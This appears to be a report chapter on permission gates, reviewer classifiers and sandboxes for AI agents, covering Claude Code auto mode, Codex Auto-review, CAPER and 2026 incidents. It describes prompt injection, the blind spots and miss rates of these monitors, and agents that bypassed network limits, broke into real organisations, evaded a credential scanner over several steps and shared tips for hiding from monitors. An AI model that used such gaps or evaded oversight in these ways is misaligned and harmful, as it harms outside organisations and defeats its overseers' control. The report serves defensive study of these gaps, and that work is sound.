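Tests with planted instructions can overstate how well a gate works. If the model ignores the instruction, it never makes the forbidden call, but the test still counts the attack as stopped by the gate. Sharma and colleagues removed the agent from the test and presented calls directly to the gate. They built 3,551 different calls from AgentDojo's 97 tasks, including some that the task needs and many that it does not.

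In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the standing order for the rent, which requires changing payment 7 to 1,200. An unneeded call might redirect payment 6 to a stranger. Both calls use the same tool, so a rule that lists only tool names has to allow both or neither. The score for open privilege is the share of unneeded calls that the gate allows, weighted by harm. A reversible read has a weight of 1, and an irreversible action on money or other people has a weight of 27.

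The table shows three systems that apply rules Claude Sonnet 5 derives from the task. CaMeL tracks each value through a program that a trusted planner writes, and AC4A enforces permissions that a model writes once per task. The first and last rows are reference points.

| Gate | Unneeded privilege left open | Needed calls allowed | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the right tool names, any arguments | 35.5% | 100% | – |
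| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | −35.1 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 0 |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | −21.6 points |
| Exact arguments taken from the answer key | 0.2% | 91% | – |

The three systems leave much less privilege open than a list of tool names does, though the differences between them on this measure could be chance. They differ far more in how much they reduce task completion, so low open privilege does not have to mean fewer completed tasks. Systems in which a model judges each call ranged from 8% to 30%.

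In the rent task, Progent correctly allowed the change to 1,200, but it also allowed 0, 0.01 and 12,000. Its list specified the right tool and payment but didn't limit the amount. A refund gate with that flaw would allow a refund of any size.

Sharma and colleagues also ran each system again on identical input. Progent gave the same verdict on only 92.5% of the calls because, although code applied the rules consistently, a model had written new rules for the second run. An operator that wants the same verdict every time needs to review its rules and then keep them fixed.

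The benchmark's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels in Ajar. The rest follow from how Sharma and colleagues constructed the calls, so some of the privilege they count as unneeded may be open to dispute.

### What the rules miss

A gate can enforce only the rules written for it. Denying by default blocks unlisted tools, but an allowed tool may have arguments that nobody thought to restrict. Suresh and Gao report that some of the attacks that still succeeded against AgentCap used such arguments, while others used a field that the policy had not marked as untrusted. If the shop's refund tool has an optional argument for the destination account, but the shop restricts only the amount and the customer, an attacker can have a permitted refund of 190 dollars sent to another account.

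Other arguments only refer to data stored elsewhere. If the refund tool takes an order number and calculates the amount itself, the call is `refund(order=88213)`, which contains no amount to check against a 200-dollar limit. The gate can look up the order, as the airline gates do, but somebody could change the order between the check and the payment. In Amazon's medical example, the booking tool takes only a date and time, so a rule on its arguments can't check which patient the appointment is for.

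Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can decide from the call and the current records. The method doesn't cover cases that the shop's handbook leaves to staff discretion, so the gate has to send those to a person or a model.

General-purpose tools are the hardest to control with fixed rules. If the shop gives its agent a shell so that it can process spreadsheets, the agent might call `run("python settle.py")`. The call contains only the program's file name, so the gate would have to work out what the program does, and the agent may have just written it. A list of permitted commands has the same weakness as a coding agent's allow rule for Python. The program might also pay refunds without calling the refund tool. To prevent that, the shop has to restrict the files and network connections the program can use.

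## Models that judge an agent's actions, 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave their coding agents a reviewer, a second model that decides whether the agent's action may proceed. A fixed rule cannot determine what `python settle.py` will do, but the reviewer can interpret the script, and it can also interpret a vague request. It doesn't tire, whereas a developer who has already approved fifty commands may not read the next one closely. But its verdicts are predictions, so its error rates matter as much as its design.

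Some customers had already tried the idea. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who wrote a program that sent each pending Claude Code action to a small model. The program approved about 90% of actions automatically and passed the sensitive ones to a person. The engineer shelved it when Anthropic released auto mode.

### How auto mode sorts an agent's calls

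Calls that the user's deny and ask rules don't settle fall into three tiers, which Anthropic described in March 2026:

1. **Safe tools.** Calls that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run unchecked. So do calls that match one of the user's narrow allow rules.
2. **Edits in the project.** The agent may change files in the project folder without a check, because the developer can review those changes later through version control.
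3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and edits elsewhere go to the classifier.

The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, works in two stages. In the first, it is told to block when in doubt and answers yes or no with a single token. Calls that it doesn't flag are allowed to run. For a flagged call, the classifier gets the same text with a different final instruction, reasons step by step and gives the final verdict. The second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation because the two prompts differ only at the end.

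Suppose a developer at the shop asks Claude Code to fix how the refund agent counts the daily total and to "clean up old branches".

| Call | Tier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read `totals.py` | 1 | Runs |
| Edit `totals.py` | 2 | Runs |
| Run a test script | 3 | The first stage lets it run |
| Delete all branches on the shared server whose names begin with "test" | 3 | The first stage flags it and the second blocks it |

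The last call resembles a case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents. The deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Under its instructions, the classifier must treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. It must also judge an action by its effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script.

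The rest of the prompt contains more than twenty default block rules, a short list of exceptions and a description of what the organisation trusts. By default, that description covers only the repository the agent is working in. An organisation can add its own servers and storage so the classifier doesn't treat every upload to them as a leak.

### What the reviewer receives

Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose, because the agent might justify an action with a false claim such as "the user already approved this". It also removes tool results, because text from strangers enters the conversation through them. If a file contains a planted instruction to post a password to a website, the classifier never receives the instruction, but it does receive the tool call that would post the password, an action the user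 didn't ask for.

Anthropic tried two other inputs for the classifier. The classifier did worse on a set of real dangerous actions when the input included the prose and the tool results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

This design prevents the classifier from checking where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. AgentCap and TraceGrant, which check the source of each argument, depend on the information that auto mode discards. The agent still reads the tool results, so a separate filter scans them first and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions.

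Auto mode also takes permission from the user's messages. When Sharma and colleagues put their test calls in the user's message, auto mode allowed every one, so they moved the calls to the system prompt to get meaningful verdicts. Like TraceGrant's contracts, auto mode therefore suits a developer's own computer better than a refund agent that takes requests from customers.

The same problem arises when an agent delegates work to a second agent, because the second agent receives its instructions as a user message. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the real user's request is still available for comparison. It checks the second agent's actions again before returning the results, in case planted text has misled that agent in the meantime.

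### The first published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 dangerous actions from their real sessions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to the wrong place.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real dangerous actions allowed | Synthetic leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
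| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives, but it also more than doubles the share of real dangerous actions that get through. With only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so the classifier may do better or worse on dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

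In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's prompt, but found no version that did more good than harm.

As with content filters, the share of blocks that are correct depends on how often something dangerous comes up. Suppose 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier judges 100,000 calls:

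| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous calls | 83 | 17 |
| 99,900 harmless calls | 400 | 99,500 |

About one in six of the 483 blocks is correct. The first stage alone would make 93 correct blocks and about 8,500 wrong ones. If only 1 call in 10,000 is dangerous, the full classifier makes about 8 correct blocks and still makes 400 wrong ones, so 98% of its blocks are wrong.

The gate can still be worthwhile because a harmful call it misses might delete a database, while a wrong block usually leads to only one more attempt. After a block, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer way without circumventing the block.

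Because most calls are harmless, the number of blocks is a poor measure of a classifier's success. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May contained a denial, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls and these errors are independent, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Gusto could therefore have seen the same figure without any dangerous calls. Someone would have to read a sample of the denials to estimate how many were justified.

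### Hardening and commissioned tests

Anthropic's later results come from different sets of actions, so they don't show how far the 17% has fallen. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the comparison with 1,053 testers, but those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the right decision in the 52 real cases often depended on what the user had meant.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that the classifier missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those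 that the old version had caught. On these attacks, the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

With these additions, the classifier gets some facts from other software, but it still doesn't read the agent's account of the situation. For example, a `git push` can be routine or a leak depending on whether the destination is private or public, which the text of the command may not reveal. Anthropic also added a category of hard denials, which are actions the classifier is designed never to approve. A user who wants to send company secrets to an outside address must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

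Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to measure how well coding agents resist planted instructions. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each on several models, with and without a reviewer.

| Agent | Successful attacks without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 for each of three models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

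Anthropic presents the zeros as a result for auto mode, but the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The test is better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer, which cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. The ten runs of each scenario are also closely related. If only the 72 scenarios are counted as independent, even a result of zero successful attacks is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 4%.

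The programmer Simon Willison, who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents in 2026, wrote that he wanted more independent confirmation of the result. He suggested a malicious third-party software package as one attack to consider.

### Ambiguous requests and unchecked edits

The first independent evaluation of auto mode appeared less than two weeks after its launch and found much worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of work on servers and software releases. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left open exactly what the agent could touch, how much damage it might do or how risky the task was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with the correct one.

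| | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 81.0% | – |
| The 160 actions that reached the classifier | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Of the 160 actions it judged, the classifier blocked about 30% of the dangerous ones and 32% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling the two apart. Ji and colleagues chose the prompts to be ambiguous, and they note that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary work. Both studies found the same weakness, though, since most of the misses Anthropic examined also depended on how much the user had authorised. Ji and colleagues' study predates the hardening, so the current version may do better.

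The other 93 actions, or 36.8%, were edits to files in the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Agents could often achieve a command's effect by editing a file, and they did so without an attacker prompting them when the usual command-line tool was unavailable. The gap was widest in tasks to clean up old files and resources, where auto mode let 92.9% of dangerous actions through.

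Edits inside the project folder never reach the classifier, which violates Anderson's condition that the mechanism operate on every reference. A better classifier would not fix this. Version control makes up for the missing check when the file is source code that somebody will review before release, but not when a running system reads the file immediately. If the shop's payment service took its refund limit from a file in the project folder, an edit would change real refunds before any reviewer saw it. The shop should keep such settings outside the folder, where edits do go to the classifier, or preferably where the agent can't write at all.

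### The same operation with different permission

A reviewer should change its verdict when the permission changes, even if the action stays the same. For example, an employee may issue a $75 refund while she has an active delegation for refunds of up to $100, but not after the delegation is revoked. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthorizationPairs, a benchmark built on such contrasts. Each of its 50 scenarios places one operation in four contexts, two that permit it and two that forbid it, so a reviewer that always gives the same verdict is wrong in half of them. Three security experts labelled the 200 contexts independently and agreed on 186.

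The table gives the results for the 160 test contexts. An operation ran only if the software could read the reviewer's answer as an approval.

| Reviewer | Forbidden operations allowed, of 80 | Lawful operations allowed, of 80 | Unusable answers, of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo Guardrails self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
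| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Qwen3Guard, a content filter included as a control, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations because it looks for harmful content, and an unauthorized refund contains none. The two perfect scores show that a model can follow written permissions when it receives all the evidence in a short text. Real agents' conversations are longer, and the evidence may be missing or false.

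Jing and colleagues also found that the software can block an operation that the model has not denied. In one test, they asked Qwen3.5-9B to list the policy's requirements and the evidence for each along with its verdict. None of the 80 forbidden operations ran, but the model had denied only 22 of them. In the other 58 cases, the software could not read the model's badly formatted answer and blocked the operation by default. The same fault stopped 67 of the 80 lawful operations, and only 10 went ahead.

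When the researchers forced the model's output into the required format, every answer became readable, and the gate allowed 71 lawful operations and still no forbidden ones. In repeated runs with some randomness in the model's answers, up to 6 forbidden operations got through. The longer format also changed some verdicts. The model had allowed the 75-dollar refund under an active delegation when asked only for a verdict, but wrongly denied it in the new format. A team that changes its reviewer's answer format should therefore rerun its important lawful cases one by one, since the total number allowed can rise even when the reviewer starts denying a refund it used to allow.

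When two reviewers must both approve an action, their false positives accumulate, as they do with other monitors in series. Jing and colleagues measured this on 1,215 access requests from public examples for two policy engines, Cedar and OpenFGA, using the engines' decisions as the correct answers.

| First reviewer | Second reviewer | Wrong approvals removed | Lawful requests newly denied |
|---|---|---|---|
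| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | 260 of 261 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1 of 1 | 171 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | 0 of 1 | 109 |

The second pairing makes sense only if one wrong approval does more harm than 171 wrong denials. Over a third of the requests in that test were forbidden. Most organisations would probably have a smaller share, and the pairing would then add even more wrong denials for each wrong approval it prevented. A second reviewer helps if it catches the first one's errors, which the team can learn only by testing the two together.

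The policy engine is the best reviewer for these requests because it gets all of them right by definition. A model is more useful for questions that rules can't express, such as whether a photograph shows a broken kettle.

### Running a command before judging it

A reviewer that perfectly understands what an agent is permitted to do can still fail if the text of a command doesn't show what the command does. For example, `make clean && make` tells a program called Make to clear out old files and rebuild the software, following instructions in a file called a Makefile. Depending on those instructions, the same command can delete only temporary files or delete the source code and its history.

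Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a system called CAPER that runs the command first and decides afterwards whether to keep the result:

1. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works. The container has no network connection.
2. It runs the command and records which files the command reads and changes, what it prints and where it tries to connect. The agent does not get the output yet.
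3. It condenses this record into a short report. In one of the tests, the median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record.
4. A model compares the report with the user's request and the conversation so far.
5. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Ligatti and colleagues' monitors could not easily hold back an action when the program needed its result for the next step. CAPER avoids this problem for local commands by running the command to get a real result and delaying only the commitment until the verdict.

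The researchers tested CAPER on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which a legitimate request can lead to harm. They also built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these is paired with a task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
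|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER in Claude Code, in place of auto mode's classifier | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER in the researchers' own software | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The researchers tested auto mode with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier, so its figures don't describe what Anthropic's customers get. The second and third rows allow a fair comparison of the two methods because both used these models in Claude Code. The advantage is much smaller on SABER, which another group built, than on the tasks CAPER's developers designed around hidden effects.

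A further test ran CAPER's own reviewer on the hidden-harm tasks without the report. The reviewer let 17.6% of the tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, compared with 7.8% and 1.0% when it had the report. When a model instead predicted the effects by reading the code, only 3.9% of the tasks ended in harm, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Observing the effects therefore helped mainly by letting the reviewer approve harmless commands.

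Who makes the decision also matters. YoloFS, an earlier system, shows the agent what its command changed and lets the agent undo it. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the 102 hidden-harm tasks still ended in harm, mostly because the agent undid nothing.

CAPER adds about half a second to each command it approves, and the whole approval takes a median of 3.2 seconds. More seriously, it can roll back only what happens inside the container, so it can't undo a refund. With the network off, the payment service also can't return the confirmation number that the refund agent needs. CAPER leaves file edits to the agent's own software, so it has the same gap as auto mode for edits that are harmful by themselves. A program might also delay its harmful step until after the approval. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the system.

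### Review at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what its programs can reach. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands, but it cannot use the network. It must ask permission to do anything more. Until April 2026, users either answered these requests themselves or switched the restrictions off. OpenAI then added Auto-review, which sends the requests to a second agent.

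*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. A person therefore had to answer 3 requests instead of 720.

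The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that it seldom blocks what users would allow, though users' approvals are weak evidence that the requests were safe. On synthetic cases of agents exceeding their instructions, the reviewer caught 90.3%. It caught 99.3% of attacks that used planted instructions to run malicious code or steal data, and 90.2% when the test also included deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional attacks it missed too minor to block. They do not report how often the reviewer blocks harmless requests that are as hard to judge as the test cases.

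OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite choices about what the reviewer should read. According to the *Auto-review* documentation, OpenAI's reviewer receives relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts itself. It could therefore check where job abc123 came from, but planted text and the agent's own justifications can also reach it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, but they don't say whether the extra text was the cause.

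| | Auto mode | Auto-review | CAPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Most shell commands, web requests and outside tools | Requests to leave the sandbox | Every shell command, after a trial run |
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages, tool calls and some facts about the repository | Also tool results and the agent's messages | The conversation and a report of observed effects |
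| What it does not review | Edits in the project folder | Anything the sandbox allows | File edits |

A user who disagrees with a denial in Codex can approve that exact action for one more attempt. The request goes back to the reviewer, which takes the approval into account but can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Codex stops the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. If the reviewer takes too long, Codex sends the agent a message that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

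Auto-review depends on the sandbox more than the other two systems do. An agent can delete the user's source files inside the permitted folder without triggering a review. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harmful actions in their tests would not have reached it. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model that deliberately hides its intent could also act within the sandbox, or phrase its requests to look harmless.

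If too many routine requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. A company could let its coding agent write to one more folder or run one specific test command, but it should avoid broad rules, such as one that allows every Python program.

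## Limits on network, files and credentials, and the incidents of 2026

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach without anyone having to work out what `python settle.py` is for. Similarly, a list of permitted network destinations limits the agent's connections, and credentials that cover a single task limit its access to accounts. If the script cannot open the record of daily totals or connect to the payment service, wrongly approving the command does much less harm.

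Without such limits, an agent can usually reach whatever the person who started it can. Ableidinger (2026), in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*, notes that on a laptop this often includes the network, the files and the credentials in memory. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, advises individuals not to give agents broad or unrestricted access.

### Three limits for the refund agent

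In a sandbox, the operating system blocks the programs inside from certain operations. The refund agent's container has its own view of the disk, and the shop can make all of it read-only except one working folder. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks the request, much as Anderson's reference monitor would. But containers on one machine share a kernel, and a modern kernel is far larger than GCOS III, which Anderson thought too large to analyse. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which adds a second boundary.

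For the network, Kubernetes by default lets a pod connect to any address. This policy restricts every pod in the namespace `agents` to a proxy, a program that forwards permitted connections:

```
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: agents-only-through-proxy
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Egress"]
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
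        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8080
```

`Egress` means outgoing traffic. The policy blocks all of it except connections to port 8080 in the namespace `gateway`, where the proxy runs. The proxy checks each destination against a list, like those in Microsoft's network rules for hosted agents. The refund agent needs two entries on this list, the model vendor's API and the shop's own refund service. The payment service is not listed, so a script that the agent writes cannot pay anyone directly.

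Another policy in the same namespace can add allowed destinations, so anyone permitted to create policies there can loosen the restriction. The cluster's network software must also support such policies. If it doesn't, Kubernetes stores the policy but nothing enforces it, so the shop should test it by trying a connection that ought to be blocked.

The third limit replaces a permanent password with a short-lived token:

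1. A customer logs in and opens a case about order 88213.
2. Ordinary software checks that the order is hers and requests a token from the shop's credential service. The signed token allows one refund on this order, up to 200 dollars, within ten minutes.
3. The agent's software keeps the token and attaches it to the refund call. The model never receives it, so no planted instruction can make the model reveal it.
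4. The refund service checks the signature, order, amount and expiry, pays the refund and marks the token as used.

Suppose a bad merge raises the limit in the tool-call rule to 2,000 dollars. The refund service would still refuse a call for 1,900 dollars, unless the credential service reads its limit from the same settings file, in which case both checks would fail. The table shows how each limit handles actions that a faulty tool-call rule has let through.

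| Action | Read-only sandbox | Destination list | Token for one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund of 1,900 dollars | passes | passes | stopped |
| A script that contacts the payment service directly | passes | stopped | stopped, if that service accepts only the refund service's credentials |
| A script that resets a file of daily totals | stopped | passes | passes |
| Customer addresses sent to a stranger's website | passes | stopped | passes |
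| One customer's address included in a reply to another | passes | passes | passes |
| A refund of 190 dollars for a kettle that arrived intact | passes | passes | passes |

In the last two rows, the agent misuses something it needs for its job. A destination list has the same weakness if it includes a site where strangers can write. If the shop allows a code-hosting site, it normally allows every account on that site. Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits on a public wiki to AI agents, which used it to share tips for cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. To allow research on such a site but block such edits, a proxy would have to distinguish reading a page from editing it.

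### Test networks that were open or had a gap

Most of the well-documented incidents of 2026 began in training or evaluation, where developers had not applied all the safeguards they use for customers, but the agents still entered real systems.

The simplest failure was a missing network limit. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies on a test network. The models were told in their prompt that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the environment. In six runs, three models entered the systems of three real organisations. In the worst case, a model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. Another published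 a malicious package on a public software registry, where 15 systems ran it before the registry's security removed it after about an hour.

Anthropic found the cases only when it reviewed old runs, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. The two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed nothing. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review. According to an incident database entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), it also halted training for a time. The company says that testing every path to the internet before a run and watching the logs live might have prevented the incidents. It plans more monitoring and stricter checks on vendors. The newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but the oldest carried on, so the models' own judgement could not replace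 a closed network.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes that had no internet access but could connect to an internal service for software packages. That service could reach the internet, so by Anderson's reasoning it was part of the gate. Agents exploited flaws in it to leave each other messages and to get online, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandboxes without finding the flaws.

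An OpenAI team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a July outage of the package service did not know how important these findings were. They had the service rebuilt and resumed the evaluations, and agents were online again by 8 July. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the runs. It has since built controls meant to prevent a single compromised service from providing a route to the internet.

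On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the internet despite its network restrictions. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it sent questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, a news agency report carried by Business Standard, says that a proxy blocked the agent's direct request but the network filtering had a gap elsewhere. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The automatic stop then failed, which left staff unsure whether the run should have ended. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

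The monitor worked, but the filter had a gap and the stop mechanism failed open. OpenAI added blocking at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. It also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

### Agents with permission to use the internet

Some tasks need the open internet, which leaves the destination's own access controls as the main safeguard. In June, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The portal blocked its access to some of the data, and the agent found a way around the block (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). It opened non-public files, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

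A destination list would hardly have helped, because the portal was a sensible place to look for medical statistics. The weak access control was on the portal itself, which Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* calls a dated legacy system. OpenAI's agent was an internal one and ran without the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI found the breach in a review of past runs and had recorded it by 12 August. It waited until 10 September to report it, by emailing an address for tips from the public, and the responsible agency's staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. Government systems had not detected the breach, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without the email (Information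 Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

The minister responsible has asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies affected parties even before it understands what happened, and that an alarm sounds if a model in testing uses the internet in an unintended way. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company alerted New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours. The Australian government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including mandatory reporting of such breaches, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

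The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in an evaluation that began on 25 July, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt named the test networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond that scope, two of them by an OpenAI model. Restricting network access to the test networks and a few download sites would have enforced that scope, but made the evaluation somewhat less realistic.

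### A deleted production database

Pitis and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's production database in April 2026 despite its system prompt. The agent must have had a credential that allowed the deletion. A read-only credential, or one for a test copy, would have prevented it whatever the agent's reason for issuing the command. Backups help only if the agent's credential can't delete them too.

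The incidents in training and evaluation are a poor guide to how often this happens to customers. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with the software and system prompt of the public ChatGPT. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did, but it reports no test of this. Even a much lower rate can produce serious incidents when customers run far more sessions than a laboratory does.

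### How long the breaches lasted

| Case | Start | Noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations | April, for the earliest | 23 July | About three months |
| Internet access through OpenAI's package service | 26 May | 19 July, by the alert that led to a stop | 54 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Up to 55 days |
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | The same day | 15 minutes |

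Delay matters because limits on reach cap the damage per token or per connection, and the total keeps growing until somebody steps in. Suppose an attacker controls the refund agent and the shop issues 2,000 tokens a month, each good for 200 dollars. The most he can take is

```
loss ≤ 200 dollars × tokens issued before someone stops the agent
```

That comes to about 1,400 dollars in two and a half hours and about 730,000 dollars in 55 days. The shop can lower this maximum by having the credential service stop issuing tokens when the day's total is unusually high.

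The fall from weeks to minutes is consistent with OpenAI's investment in live monitoring after July, though the table cannot include breaches that nobody has noticed. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents and was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data in October.

Case reports also cannot show how often the gates worked, because a blocked connection seldom becomes an incident. Anthropic reports that six of the 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access ended in an intrusion. But judging a network limit would require knowing how many models tried to get past it and how many succeeded.

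### Monitoring sequences of actions

On 20 July 2026, the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI described a monitor that judges an agent's whole course of action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that checks on single actions had failed with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use a credential. The model then took several steps that could each look acceptable but together defeated the scanner.

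OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built the new monitor. It reviews the sequence of actions so far for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the work and may let it continue. Like Schneider's automaton for the daily limit, this monitor takes earlier actions into account, but it makes a prediction instead of computing an exact sum. It also depends on a record of actions that the agent cannot alter.

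OpenAI tested the monitor and other new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low in severity. OpenAI gives no numbers, and a model does not always misbehave in the same way when a situation is replayed. The severity rating seems generous, because one of the misses was a command that would have ended every process the agent was allowed to end on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

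OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It was still adjusting the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions to users, but doesn't say how often these occurred. During those weeks, agents in its cybersecurity evaluations were breaking into Hugging Face. The company already monitored the written reasoning of many models during training, but didn't do so in these evaluations.

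After the attack, OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This probably overstates the monitor's effectiveness, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve detection of this behaviour. The company also found that Auto-review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI does not report how many harmless runs either system would have flagged.

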